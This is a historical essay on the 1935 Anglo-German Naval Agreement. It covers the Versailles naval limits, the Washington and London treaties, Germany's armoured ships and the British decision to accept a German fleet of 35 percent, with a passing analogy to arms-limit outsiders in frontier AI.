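# The 1935 Anglo-German Naval Agreement and Separate Deals with Powers Outside an Arms Limit

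## Two sets of naval limits and Germany's place in them, 1919 to 1932

The Anglo-German Naval Agreement was an exchange of notes between the British and German governments on 18 June 1935. Britain accepted a German navy of up to 35 percent of the total tonnage of the British Commonwealth's fleets, and up to 45 percent in submarines. Until then, the Treaty of Versailles of 1919 had limited Germany to a small coastal fleet with no submarines. Britain acted alone, two months after joining France and Italy in condemning German breaches of the treaty. Adolf Hitler's government renounced the agreement on 28 April 1939, four months before the Second World War began. A common view is that the agreement broke up a system of restraint that several powers had upheld together.

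Whether that verdict is right depends on what the system was and whether Germany had ever belonged to it. A limitation regime is a set of agreed or imposed rules that caps what several powers may build or sell. It does not bind an outsider, meaning a power that could build the limited thing but is not a party. Members can ignore the outsider, press it to join, or strike a separate deal with it. Governments later struck such deals with India over nuclear trade and with China over missile exports, and the same choice arises over new entrants to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

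Two sets of naval limits were in force in the early 1930s. The victors of the First World War imposed one on Germany in 1919. Five of them negotiated the other among themselves, at Washington in 1922 and at London in 1930.

### The naval clauses of Part V

Part V of the Treaty of Versailles restricted Germany's army, navy and air force. Its naval clauses, which the U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)* prints with official notes, let Germany keep six battleships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats in commission. The battleships belonged to classes older than HMS Dreadnought, the British ship of 1906 that had made every earlier battleship obsolete. Article 191 banned submarines, even for commercial use. The navy could have no more than 15,000 men. Officers had to enlist for 25 years and sailors for 12, so the navy could not build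 up a reserve by training large numbers of men for a year or two each.

Germany had already lost its modern ships. The Allies had interned the best of them at Scapa Flow, in the north of Scotland, where the German crews sank them on 21 June 1919. The treaty then required Germany to surrender eight more battleships, eight light cruisers, 42 destroyers and 50 torpedo boats, and to break up every surface warship still under construction.

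Germany could build new warships only to replace old ones. A battleship or cruiser had to be twenty years old before Germany could replace it, and a destroyer or torpedo boat fifteen. Article 190 also capped the displacement of each replacement, which is the weight of water a ship pushes aside and equals the weight of the ship. The caps were 10,000 tons for an armoured ship, 6,000 for a light cruiser, 800 for a destroyer and 200 for a torpedo boat. Multiplied by the permitted numbers, they come to 108,000 tons, the total that Hall (1982) gives for the Versailles fleet in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*. The article set no maximum calibre for a replacement ship's guns. A separate clause left the Allied powers to fix the allowance of arms on board.

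The naval clauses carried no end date. While the terms were still in draft, the American admiral William Benson, an Allied adviser, opposed any limit on the German fleet after the final peace unless the League of Nations imposed it, according to a text held by the Naval History and Heritage Command. Under the preamble to Part V, Germany was to disarm in order to make possible "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations" (*Nazi Conspiracy and Aggression*, under *Versailles Treaty, Part V*, 1946). German governments could therefore argue that the other powers owed them something in return, and their demand for Gleichberechtigung, or equality of rights, rested largely on that argument.

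### The limits negotiated at Washington and London

The war had left the victors with more warships than they needed, and the United States in particular wanted to spend less. It called a conference at Washington, where Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty on 6 February 1922. The treaty mainly dealt with capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that formed the core of a fleet. It set both quantitative limits, which cap the total tonnage or number of ships a power may have, and qualitative limits, which cap the size or gun calibre of any single ship.

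The quantitative limits below follow the treaty text in Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

| Power | Capital ships kept in 1922 (tons) | Ceiling on replacement capital ships (tons) | Ceiling on aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| United States | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
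| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The figures of 525,000, 315,000 and 175,000 tons were ceilings on the fleets that each power could build as its old ships wore out. In 1922, Britain, France and Italy were all above their ceilings. The U.S. State Department notes give the ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, although the capital ship tonnages put France and Italy nearer to 1.67. With a few named exceptions, no party could lay down a new capital ship for ten years.

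The qualitative limits were 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns for a capital ship, and 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns for any other fighting ship except an aircraft carrier. Navies weighed their ships differently, so the negotiators agreed on a common measure called "standard displacement", the weight of a ship complete, crewed and ready for sea, with its ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers.

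The Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, so competition shifted to those ships. Pen and Sword's summary of *Warships After London* describes a race to build long-range submarines and "treaty cruisers" that went up to the limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. According to the summary, France and Japan in particular used the lack of limits on numbers to offset their inferiority in capital ships. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to set such limits, but the London treaty of 22 April 1930 set them for three of the five powers.

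The London treaty limited each power's total tonnage in each category of warship. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces the definitions. A cruiser was a surface warship, other than a capital ship or carrier, of more than 1,850 tons or with a gun above 5.1 inches. The treaty split cruisers into two sub-categories, those with guns above 6.1 inches and those with guns of 6.1 inches or less, called light cruisers here. A destroyer was anything smaller than a cruiser on both measures, apart from minor craft that the treaty exempted. Submarines were a separate category and were generally limited to 2,000 tons each. The total tonnage limits applied at the end of 1936, and Britain's ranged from 52,700 tons for submarines to 192,200 tons for light cruisers. A power could transfer tonnage only between light cruisers and destroyers, and only up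 to a tenth of the receiving category's total.

The London treaty extended the holiday on building capital ships to the end of 1936 and required more old ships to be scrapped. This reduced the British allowance to about 475,000 tons, according to figures the First Lord of the Admiralty later gave in Hansard, *HC Deb 26 June 1935 vol 303 cc1120-2W* (1935). France and Italy could not agree on their relative strength and stayed out of the category limits. Even without Germany, then, the negotiated system had one set of rules for five powers and a tighter set for three.

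### A limit without a seat

The Washington treaty gave its five parties rights that Germany did not have under Part V of the Versailles treaty. Each party had to tell the others the displacement, dimensions and keel date of every new capital ship and carrier. A party that thought a change of circumstances had affected its security could call a conference to amend the terms. Any party could end the treaty at the end of 1936 or later by giving two years' notice, as Japan did in December 1934. Germany also had no vote in the conferences where the other powers set the size of their own fleets.

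Germany, in turn, was not a party to the Washington or London treaties, so it did not have to notify their signatories when it laid down warships, and their rules on gun calibre did not apply to it. The Washington treaty's rules about non-parties dealt only with supply. A party's shipyards could build a warship for a non-party only within the treaty's limits on size and guns, and no party could sell or give its own warships to a foreign navy. These rules did not limit what a non-party built in its own shipyards, and Germany's were among the best in the world.

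The negotiators at London saw the risk and addressed it in Article 21 of their treaty. If new construction by a power outside the category limits affected a party's security, that party could build above its own limit after telling the others why. The others could then make proportionate increases. This let the parties respond to outside construction, but it also meant that one outsider's building programme could raise the totals of all three. The article covered only cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The London treaty had no similar provision for capital ships, and the German problem first appeared in capital ships, or something close to them.

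### The *Deutschland*

Germany's old battleships began to reach replacement age in the 1920s. The Allies had assumed that 10,000 tons would buy only a slow, short-ranged vessel for coast defence, of the kind the Scandinavian navies had. German designers looked at that option and eventually chose something else. The *Deutschland*, which took its name from the old class it helped to replace, was a *Panzerschiff* (armoured ship) with six 11-inch guns, diesel engines, a speed of 26 knots or more and a range of some 10,000 nautical miles at 20 knots. The yard at Kiel laid it down in February 1929 and launched it in May 1931, and two sister ships followed. (The State Department's note dates the keel to June 1928, which is before the German government had authorised the ship.)

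The designers offset this weight with savings elsewhere. They welded most of the hull, where other navies still used rivets, and used light metals in the armament. A newspaper report of May 1931 in Papers Past, the New Zealand press archive, put the savings at 1,000 tons from welding and another 550 from light metals. The ship still exceeded the cap. *Psychology and Reasoning in the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, 1935–1939* (Hoerber, 2009) lists the *Deutschland* at 11,700 tons. Other figures for its standard displacement are closer to 10,600, and both are above what Germany declared.

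Even the declared figure was hard to interpret. The Versailles treaty limited the ship, but Germany described it as 10,000 tons *standard*, the Washington treaty's measure, which leaves out fuel. A long-range ship carries a great deal of fuel. In March 1929 a member of parliament asked the Admiralty what the tonnage would be by the method in use when the Allies drew up the Versailles treaty. The Admiralty replied that nobody could estimate the difference, because Germany had published nothing about the fuel (Hansard, *HC Deb 07 March 1929 vol 226 c580W*, 1929).

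Under the Washington definitions, the *Deutschland* was a capital ship, because any new warship with a gun above 8 inches counted as one, whatever its size. That put it in the same category as battleships more than three times as heavy. It had the displacement of a treaty cruiser but guns that no treaty cruiser could carry. The British press called it a "pocket battleship", and the *Ashburton Guardian*'s “Pocket Battleship” (1928) explained the alarm: the ship would be fast enough to escape any capital ship except a battlecruiser and strong enough to overpower anything smaller. The 1931 report in Papers Past supposed that its guns could dispose of two 10,000-ton cruisers before they came within range.

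Germany's armoured ships were awkward for the Admiralty, which had to protect merchant shipping across the oceans, because the treaties Britain had signed ruled out the obvious reply, a cruiser with 11-inch guns. Such a ship would have counted as a capital ship, and Britain could lay down no capital ships before 1937. Once the London treaty had disposed of the *Tiger*, Britain had only three fast capital ships, the battlecruisers *Hood*, *Renown* and *Repulse*. France and Italy could still build capital ships, since the treaty let them use replacement tonnage left over from 1927 and 1929. Some of the fear was surely exaggerated. Hoerber thinks the threat that Britain perceived, and Germany advertised, far outweighed the ships' fighting power. Three armoured ships could not contest command of the sea, but they could tie down a large number of British ships in wartime without being good battleships.

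The German navy understood that the design had bargaining value and reportedly offered to stop work on the first ship in return for admission to the Washington treaty with 125,000 tons of capital ships, about 24 percent of the British figure. Britain and the United States were inclined to make concessions, but France refused because admission on those terms would have set aside the naval clauses of Versailles. The Allies had no legal means of stopping the ship, since it broke no Versailles rule that they could point to. When the French raised the matter at the London conference, the German Foreign Office called it a "poisoned bullet", according to a February 1930 telegram in Papers Past's *Big Cruiser Programme*. A Berlin newspaper added that the defence ministry meant to build to the Versailles limits whatever the French hinted.

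Hall concludes that the breakdown of the Washington and London system exposed the weakness of a regime that was neither geographically nor technically comprehensive. The *Deutschland* illustrates both gaps, because a country outside the treaties built it to a formula the members had not provided for. The ship is weaker evidence that the system was failing by 1932. According to the U.S. State Department notes, the two treaties governed the ratios between about nine tenths of the world's naval armament, and extending their principles to smaller navies did not look especially difficult. A draft convention of December 1930 proposed to do that for all 59 states at the League's disarmament conference, including Germany. The conference opened at Geneva on 2 February 1932, but a dispute over armies held it up.

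## The failed search for a general settlement with Germany, 1932 to April 1935

Before settling with Germany alone, Britain spent three years trying and failing to bring it into a wider agreement. Szudarek's study of British motives, *Brytyjsko-niemiecki układ morski z 18 czerwca 1935 roku* (2017), treats the 1935 agreement as largely a consequence of that failure. Britain held throughout that Germany could not unilaterally release itself from Part V of the Treaty of Versailles, but that the powers could agree to replace it with something less severe. The size of the forces offered to Germany and what Germany would have to give in return both changed several times.

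### Equal rights at Geneva

In February 1932, two weeks after the disarmament conference opened at Geneva, the German delegation proposed a single system of disarmament that would apply equally to every country, according to the State Department's *List of Papers*. The other powers could meet that demand by disarming or by letting Germany rearm. Britain preferred disarmament and proposed "qualitative disarmament", under which all the powers would cut back or give up particular types of weapon. France would not reduce its forces without new security guarantees, which Britain was unwilling to give. An American account in the online library ibiblio adds that France wanted the United States as well as Britain to join a system to enforce the limits on Germany.

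In September 1932 Germany stopped taking part in the disarmament conference. To bring it back, the United States, Britain, France and Italy joined it on 11 December in signing a declaration that promised Germany "equality of rights in a system which would provide security for all nations". According to a press report in Papers Past, Britain, France and Italy agreed to write this principle into the disarmament convention, and the five powers expected reductions to come in stages. Germany agreed to return to the conference.

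The declaration did not settle whether equality or security would come first. Officials in Washington complained in October 1933 that the Germans stressed equality and ignored security, as a State Department telegram records. The French government read the declaration to mean that Germany could have no equality until a system of security existed.

Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. On 16 March Britain proposed a draft convention, known as the MacDonald plan after the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald. It would have given Germany an army of 200,000 men, twice the limit set by the Versailles treaty, but kept the treaty's restrictions on aircraft, heavy weapons and warships.

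That autumn Britain and France tried to revise the plan to meet French wishes. Hitler responded on 14 October by withdrawing his delegation from the conference and announcing that Germany would leave the League of Nations. The League required two years' notice, which Germany gave on 21 October, so Germany formally remained a member until October 1935. At this point Hitler offered to renegotiate Part V rather than renounce it, and asked for larger forces than the MacDonald plan had allowed. The talks ran from November 1933 to April 1934, by which time he wanted 300,000 soldiers and an air force half the size of the French one. On 17 April 1934 the French government refused.

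Whether there was a chance of a settlement, and who wasted it, is open to dispute. Sir Eric Phipps, the British ambassador in Berlin, thought that the French had wasted an opportunity to reach a deal with Hitler, and several British newspapers took the same view a year later. Britain proposed allowing Germany 200,000 soldiers in 1933, Hitler asked for 300,000 in 1934, and he announced 550,000 in 1935. The increase fits the view that French delay led Hitler to demand more, but it is equally consistent with a German government that meant to ask for more than anyone would grant.

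### The first 35 percent offer and Japan's notice

On 27 November 1934 Hitler told Phipps that he would limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one. This was the first time he had made the offer officially. Phipps thought the figure too high, because Germany had no colonies that could justify so large a navy.

The offer came while the Cabinet was deciding what to do about Part V as a whole. In March 1934 a Foreign Office memorandum had already described Part V as dead for practical purposes. Hall (1976), in *The Foreign Policy-Making Process in Britain, 1934–1935*, traces the next steps to a Cabinet committee on German rearmament, which met in November and December and worked from papers by the Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon. Simon argued that Germany still wanted legal recognition of its new forces, but would lose interest once it found that breaking the treaty had no consequences.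 Britain could therefore bargain with recognition, though not for long. Ministers had already ruled out a war to stop German rearmament.

Meanwhile, a dispute with Japan, unrelated to Germany, was weakening the negotiated naval limits. In naval talks with Britain in October and November 1934, Japan asked for equality with Britain and the United States in place of the Washington ratios. Neither power would agree. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that would end the Washington treaty on 31 December 1936, the day the London treaty also expired.

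This bears on the charge that the 1935 agreement broke up a working system. Nearly six months before Britain signed with Germany, a full member of that system had given notice to leave it, and every tonnage limit among the five powers had at most two years left to run. The system was still in force, and its members still expected to hold a conference in 1935, where they could have negotiated a replacement, with or without the old ratios. But the limits in which Britain could offer Germany a place were by then close to expiring.

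### The plan for 178,000 tons

On 25 January 1935, in preparation for a meeting with French ministers, the Foreign Office and the three armed services reported on how much German rearmament the British Empire could accept. The Admiralty was prepared to consider raising Germany's total naval tonnage from 108,000 to 178,000, with the new limit to run until 1942. The table compares the plan, as Szudarek gives it, with the Versailles limits.

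| Type of ship | Versailles limit (tons) | British plan (tons) | Ships in the British plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships and armoured ships | 60,000 | 80,000 | Three *Deutschland* class of 10,000 tons, two ships of 25,000 tons |
| Aircraft carriers | 0 | 22,000 | One |
| Heavy cruisers | 0 | 0 | None |
| Light cruisers | 36,000 | 44,000 | Seven |
| Destroyers and torpedo boats | 12,000 | 27,000 | Sixteen of 800 tons, eight of 1,500 tons, one of 1,850 tons |
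| Submarines | 0 | 5,000 | No number set |
| Total | 108,000 | 178,000 | |

The plan would have let Germany build two ships, each two and a half times the weight of anything Versailles allowed, and it would have ended the ban on submarines. But it would have allowed Germany no heavy cruisers and less than a tenth of the submarine tonnage that the London treaty allowed Britain. It also set a separate limit for each type of ship, so Germany could not have put the whole 178,000 tons into the ships that Britain feared most.

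A limit near 178,000 tons was also far below what Hitler wanted. Szudarek puts 35 percent of the Commonwealth's tonnage at 420,500 tons, and on the same basis 178,000 tons is about 15 percent. Hitler repeated the 35 percent figure to Lord Allen of Hurtwood, whom Hall describes as a private emissary of MacDonald, on the day of the British report, and four days later to Lord Lothian, another British politician who favoured an understanding with Germany. Both men reported this to MacDonald, Simon and Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader. So British ministers knew early in 1935 that the gap was wide, and that to get a limit near 178,000 tons they would have to either put pressure on Germany or offer it something it wanted in exchange.

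### The package of 3 February 1935

Britain and France set out the exchange that Britain had in mind when French ministers came to London at the start of February. Their joint statement, printed in full in *Das Communique vom 3. Februar 1935 über die Londoner Verhandlungen* (1935), began with the rule that neither Germany nor any other power limited by the peace treaties could change its obligations alone. It then proposed a general settlement "freely negotiated between Germany and the other Powers", in which new agreements on armaments would replace Part V and Germany would return to the League of Nations and join regional security pacts.

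There were three of these pacts. An eastern pact, in the version proposed in 1934 and described by Jeziorny (2016), would commit its members to give immediate help to any member attacked by another. A Central European, or Danube, pact was meant chiefly to protect Austria. An air pact would commit Britain, France, Italy, Germany and Belgium to send their air forces at once to help any of the five that another had attacked from the air without provocation.

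Each element answered an objection that had blocked the Geneva talks. France would get the security it had asked for, partly from Germany itself, and Germany would get legal recognition of its rearmament. Britain would get limits on German forces and some protection against bombing, which ministers feared most. But Britain refused France's request for talks between military staffs.

In its reply of 14 February, the German government welcomed the air pact but promised only to study the rest of the package. It argued that large negotiations cause friction if they are poorly prepared, and it invited Britain to a direct exchange of views first. Britain wrote back on 21 February to make sure the talks would cover everything in the February statement, and Germany agreed the next day.

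In February, before Germany had openly broken any part of the treaty, the Foreign Office was already considering separate naval talks. According to Hall, it intended to sound out Germany on naval plans but played this down to avoid alarming the French. It also wanted to keep France from interfering if Anglo-German negotiations came to seem desirable. Officials had not yet chosen the bilateral route, but they were keeping it open before the general settlement had failed, so it was more than a last resort.

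### Conscription and the Berlin talks

Simon was due in Berlin in early March. On 4 March the British government published a White Paper that gave German rearmament as one reason for higher defence spending, and Hitler put off the visit, pleading illness. A few days later Germany revealed that it had an air force. On 15 March the French parliament approved a temporary return to two years of military service, and on 16 March Hitler used this as a pretext for announcing conscription and an army of 36 divisions.

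*Dokumente zu den europäischen Paktverhandlungen und zur Wiederherstellung der deutschen Wehrfreiheit* (1935) prints the German law and the protests against it. The law has three short sections. The long proclamation that preceded it listed the weapons Germany had given up since 1918, including 26 capital ships and 315 submarines, and argued that the victors had broken the treaty first by failing to disarm themselves. Earlier German governments had used this argument, which came from the preamble to Part V, to ask for negotiations. Germany now used it to justify what it had already done.

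Under the February package, the powers would have recognised Germany's right to rearm once it had accepted the League and the pacts. Szudarek argues that the announcement of 16 March removed this bargaining counter, because Germany no longer needed permission for what it had already done openly. In its protest note of 18 March, Britain similarly complained that a comprehensive agreement would be hard to reach if one side presented army strengths "greatly exceeding any before suggested" as a decision already taken.

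The loss was probably smaller at sea. The German law set figures only for the army, and Germany had not announced a new naval programme. Germany could call up soldiers within months, but a battleship took years to build, and most of the fleet Hitler was asking for did not exist in March 1935. A limit on soldiers would have required Germany to send men home, while a limit on warships could still change what fleet it would have in 1940.

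France and Italy expected a joint response. On 17 March Simon advised the Cabinet against cancelling the Berlin visit. He thought that cancelling would end any chance of agreement and be unpopular with the British public, and that it might increase French and Italian pressure for firm joint action, which Britain did not want to take. The Cabinet agreed, so Britain's note of 18 March protested but also asked whether the German government still wanted the visit to go ahead. France appealed to the League Council on 20 March. The next day France and Italy sent their own protests, both declaring that they would not accept unilateral decisions as settled facts in any later negotiation.

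Simon and Anthony Eden, then Lord Privy Seal but not yet in the Cabinet, met Hitler in Berlin on 25 and 26 March. Hitler declined to discuss the February proposals as a package. He rejected the eastern pact because it would oblige Germany to give military help, and offered non-aggression treaties instead. He saw no need for a Central European pact. He accepted the idea of an air pact, but demanded air parity with Britain and France and said Germany had already caught up with the Royal Air Force. He also complained that a country without colonies was in an inferior position in the League.

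Hitler also repeated the claim to 35 percent of British naval tonnage. On 9 April, Simon told the House of Commons that Germany made this claim "with certain reserves", which left room for the figure to rise. Britain had gone to Berlin to discuss security pacts, the League, armies, air forces and navies together, but the only practical result of the two days was an agreement to hold naval talks in London, at a date still to be fixed, ahead of the conference that the naval powers were planning.

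British ministers drew opposite conclusions. Eden wrote on 27 March that there was no basis for a general agreement with Germany, and that Britain should join the other League members in reaffirming the League's principles. By the end of March, most of the Cabinet, including Simon, thought a naval agreement with Germany was necessary, although ministers had not yet accepted Hitler's ratio.

### Stresa

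The heads of the British, French and Italian governments met at Stresa, in northern Italy, from 11 to 14 April. Their joint stand, known as the Stresa Front, broke up within months. In their resolution they regretted that Germany had repudiated its obligations while the others were trying to negotiate a settlement, and stated that the size of the German rearmament programme had invalidated the numerical assumptions behind earlier disarmament plans. They confirmed their interest in an independent Austria and agreed to keep working for the eastern and air pacts. Britain and Italy reaffirmed their duties under the 1925 Locarno treaty, in which they had guaranteed Germany's western borders.

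The strongest language was in the final declaration, which Simon repeated to the League Council a few days later. According to a report held by Papers Past, he said the three powers would oppose "by all practicable means" any unilateral repudiation of treaties that might endanger the peace of Europe. The declaration did not name those means, and each government could decide what was practicable.

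France had wanted a stronger response. In a memorandum to the League of 9 April, the French government asked whether it was worth building a system of collective security if a state that repudiated its commitments suffered nothing worse than moral disapproval. At Stresa the delegations discussed sanctions at length, and the French sought a firmer British assurance that sanctions would apply in future, according to a *Daily Telegraph* report in Papers Past's *Repudiation of Treaties*. MacDonald and Simon had made clear at the start that sanctions were out of the question. The three governments agreed to recommend that the League study the problem. On 17 April the League Council condemned the German action but imposed no penalty for it. The Council also set up a committee of thirteen states to consider measures against future breaches.

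Britain's reluctance to impose sanctions came partly from a distinction between negotiated treaties and imposed ones. Eden noted in his diary that Simon was wondering whether to tell the Commons that Britain would react differently to a breach of a "dictated" treaty, meaning Versailles, than to a breach of a negotiated one such as Locarno. On this view, Germany would eventually be released from Part V, the only questions were when and how, and preventing it was not worth the risks of sanctions.

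MacDonald told the Commons on 17 April that many people had expected new commitments from Stresa, but "We have assumed none" (Hansard, 1935). Britain had also kept open the possibility of Germany joining in collective security. His statement covered the army announcement, Austria, the eastern pact and the air pact, but not navies.

Judgements of the meeting differ. André François-Poncet, the French ambassador in Berlin, remembered April 1935 as the high point of European solidarity against Hitler, and wrote that he had never seen the Nazi leadership so disconcerted. Hall thinks that Stresa produced only false hopes. Both can be right, since François-Poncet was describing the mood in Berlin, where the leaders could not know in mid-April how little Britain had promised, while Hall was judging the commitments behind the declaration.

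On 8 April, three days before the conference opened, the Cabinet had decided that Britain should work for peace through the League but take on no new obligations to guarantee European security. Germany should be an equal partner in any collective system, and Britain should avoid steps that would divide Europe into two camps. If France and Italy insisted on breaking off talks with Germany, Britain was to refuse. At about the same time, the British ambassador in Paris sent the Foreign Office a message about the planned naval talks. Robert Craigie, the official who handled the subject, wrote on it that he hoped "we shall not allow the French to deflect us from our purpose".

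## Why Britain accepted 35 percent, May and June 1935

The Admiralty wanted naval talks with Germany at least as much as Craigie, who ran the Foreign Office's American Department. From late February Sir Bolton Eyres-Monsell, the First Lord of the Admiralty and minister responsible for the navy, pressed for direct contact with Berlin. According to Szudarek, he told Eden that knowing Germany's plans would help Britain prepare for the next naval conference and, if the conference failed, protect its interests in the Far East. He also expected Germany to accept limits more readily than other countries because it was not a naval power. Craigie supported the talks in a memorandum of 7 March, but he regarded 35 percent as an opening bid that Britain could negotiate down. Germany demanded the full figure on 4 June, and Britain accepted it on 6 June.

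### The submarines and the speech

On 12 April, while the Stresa conference was still meeting, German officials gave Britain their building plans for 1935 but left out twelve submarines. On 25 April they admitted that the submarines, which the Treaty of Versailles banned, were under construction. Britain protested but kept asking for talks, which it had hoped to open on 1 May.

The British press was less forgiving. The *Observer* and the *Sunday Times* attacked Germany so fiercely that they raised the prospect of cancelling the talks, the German chargé d'affaires in London reported in a telegram held by the Jewish Virtual Library's *British Press Response to Germany's Armament* (1935). The British government announced on 26 April that German naval experts would arrive shortly, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Anglo-German Naval Agreement, June 18, 1935*, but Hitler delayed the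 talks. Phipps reported the same day that Hitler wanted to wait until after his foreign policy speech in May.

The Admiralty seems to have worried less than the newspapers did about Germany's submarines, which broke the treaty. Hall calls the Admiralty's willingness to let Germany have them the most perplexing issue in the affair. He attributes it to a strong belief there that new detection equipment had ended the submarine menace.

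Two events abroad in May may have made Britain keener to negotiate. France and the Soviet Union signed a pact of mutual assistance on 2 May, and some historians think this pushed Britain towards Germany. Hall considers the pact irrelevant to the Admiralty's motives. Others put more weight on reports from Robert Clive, the British ambassador in Tokyo, on 3 and 17 May that Japan would not attend another naval conference until the European powers had agreed limits among themselves. So unless Germany accepted a limit, Britain might have no conference at which to bargain with Japan.

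On 4 May Vice-Admiral Charles Little urged Craigie's department to do everything it could to get the German delegation to London. By then the Admiralty was ready to accept 35 percent, while the Foreign Office still thought the figure too high. The German embassy knew of the disagreement and reported it to Berlin, weakening the British position before the talks began.

On 17 May Craigie told Simon that the January plan for a German fleet of 178,000 tons was out of date. He hoped instead that the two governments would declare their building programmes for 1937 to 1942, so that Britain could limit what Germany built without giving a direct answer on 35 percent.

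Four days later, in a speech on 21 May, Hitler made that harder. He again rejected multilateral pacts of mutual assistance, said he would discuss an air pact, and for the first time offered the 35 percent limit in public. He called the ratio "fixed and abiding", according to Papers Past's *Naval Talks*. Hall concludes from German documents that Hitler staged the speech, with British encouragement, to prepare the way for talks. The German ambassador in London had sent home encouraging reports of meetings with MacDonald and Simon on 8 and 10 May.

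*The Times* said the speech could be the basis of a complete settlement with Germany. Baldwin told the Commons on 22 May that it deserved thorough study, and the next day the Foreign Office asked Phipps to find out how soon the German negotiators could come. Germany proposed 4 June.

### Three days in June

Joachim von Ribbentrop, Hitler's special envoy, led the German delegation, which included a rear-admiral and the naval attaché. Papers Past carries a *Daily Telegraph* report that Hitler had given Ribbentrop full powers to negotiate and that Ribbentrop also knew Hitler's views on an air pact. The British wanted a technical exchange of views about future naval building. If the Germans repeated the demand for 35 percent, the British meant to avoid a flat refusal and prolong the talks.

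Ribbentrop ended that plan at the first meeting, on 4 June. He said Britain must accept the ratio as final before his delegation would discuss anything else, and he wanted an answer by the end of the week. Simon replied, "It is not usual to make such conditions at the beginning of negotiations," and left the room, according to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG). Szudarek thinks British resistance was weak and partly for show, because the British suspended the talks without ending them and consultations continued at lower levels.

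The Cabinet discussed the demand on 5 June. Ministers preferred the German offer to a German fleet limited only by economic resources. Simon thought the offer might prevent unlimited building, and warned that Hitler could raise his demands if Britain did not accept at once. The ministers understood that by accepting, Britain would directly consent to a revision of the Versailles treaty, so they decided to communicate with France and Italy. But they held that Britain had the leading voice in naval matters. They left further instructions to a committee of six ministers, including MacDonald, Simon and Eyres-Monsell.

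On the same day the Naval Staff, the Admiralty's planning body, completed a memorandum on the strategic position of the British Empire. The staff recommended accepting the terms because they judged them favourable on balance and thought Germany might soon ask for more. The British negotiators reached the same conclusion. After a lunch that MacDonald gave for both delegations, a small group of senior ministers decided to continue the talks, in effect accepting Ribbentrop's condition.

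On 6 June, Simon told the Germans that Britain would accept 35 percent as the basis for further discussion, provided that the ratio applied to each category of warship as well as to the total. He called the offer historic because a sovereign state was volunteering for a permanent limit. According to the Southland Times' *Naval Talks* (1935), that day's *Morning Post* still said the talks had never been meant to produce a decision and might break up.

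On 7 June the Foreign Office informed the American, Japanese, French and Italian embassies and asked for their governments' views before it formally answered Germany. Ribbentrop had already said he hoped this consultation would be a courtesy and would not let the other powers obstruct the agreement. According to the note, which the American ambassador sent to Washington (Bingham, in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*), Germany would keep to the limit "in all circumstances". Simon left the Foreign Office the same day, and his successor, Sir Samuel Hoare, exchanged the final notes with Ribbentrop on 18 June.

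### The Admiralty's arithmetic

Hall shows from the British files that the Admiralty wanted a limit on the German fleet mainly because it feared Japan. In a war with Japan, Britain would have to send a large fleet to the Far East, where its base at Singapore was unfinished, and still keep enough ships at home to face Germany. The Admiralty argued that limiting the German fleet to 35 percent of Britain's would preserve a "two-power standard", meaning a British fleet equal to those of Japan and Germany together.

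The Washington treaty's capital ship ceilings show how this worked. They allowed Britain 525,000 tons, the same total Hoerber takes from a 1934 memorandum by Craigie. Japan's ceiling was 315,000 tons, or 60 percent of Britain's. With Germany at 35 percent, the two rivals together would have 95 percent of Britain's tonnage. The table compares that result with the January plan, which offered Germany 80,000 tons of capital and armoured ships, and with what would have happened if Japan had won the equality it was demanding.

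| Case | Japan (tons) | Germany (tons) | Both, as a share of the British fleet | British margin (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan at 60 percent, Germany under the January plan | 315,000 | 80,000 | 75 percent | 130,000 |
| Japan at 60 percent, Germany at 35 percent | 315,000 | 183,750 | 95 percent | 26,250 |
| Japan equal to Britain, Germany at 35 percent | 525,000 | 183,750 | 135 percent | 183,750 short |

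In the second case Britain leads by 26,250 tons, less than one battleship of the largest size the treaty allowed. So it still meets the two-power standard, but barely, and only while Japan stays at or below 65 percent.

Britain based Germany's permanent ratio on Japan's 60 percent ratio, which Japan had rejected six months earlier. Japan's notice to leave the Washington treaty meant that its ratio would lapse at the end of 1936.

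More British building would not have solved the problem. If Japan insisted on equality, every ton Britain added would entitle Germany to 0.35 tons more and lead Japan to add a ton. Even if Japan stopped at 525,000 tons, Britain would need about 808,000 tons (525,000 divided by 0.65) to match the German and Japanese fleets combined, or about eight more battleships of 35,000 tons each.

Total tonnage was also a poor guide to how many ships Britain could bring to a battle. The Gisborne Times' *Germany's Navy* (1935) carried an April report by the Geneva correspondent of *The Times*, who pointed out that Germany would concentrate its fleet in the North Sea and the Baltic while British ships were scattered around the world. He thought a German fleet one third the size of Britain's might equal or even outmatch the British in home waters, especially since all its ships would be new. The sum also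 left out Italy, which had a ceiling of another third of Britain's and was still a partner from Stresa in June 1935.

The Admiralty answered the Japanese objection by arguing that if Japan won equality, Britain would be in serious trouble whatever Germany did, and in worse trouble if Germany could build freely. In its view, the 35 percent limit could not guarantee safety against both countries, but it capped the German fleet and might help bring Japan to a conference.

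The Admiralty could not count on funds for a much larger fleet, so it had good reason to want rival fleets limited. In 1934 Neville Chamberlain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, had called borrowing "the broad road that leads to destruction", and his ideas on strategy had so angered the Admiralty that Eyres-Monsell wrote a forceful paper against them.

Craigie also favoured accepting the ratio because he believed that Germany mainly wanted to control the Baltic. If it did, he reasoned, Britain would be safer in the North Sea and could send more ships elsewhere in a crisis. Simon's condition about categories served the same purpose, because it would steer Germany towards a balanced fleet, with every type of ship in roughly British proportions, and away from a fleet of submarines, cruisers and long-range raiders built to attack merchant shipping.

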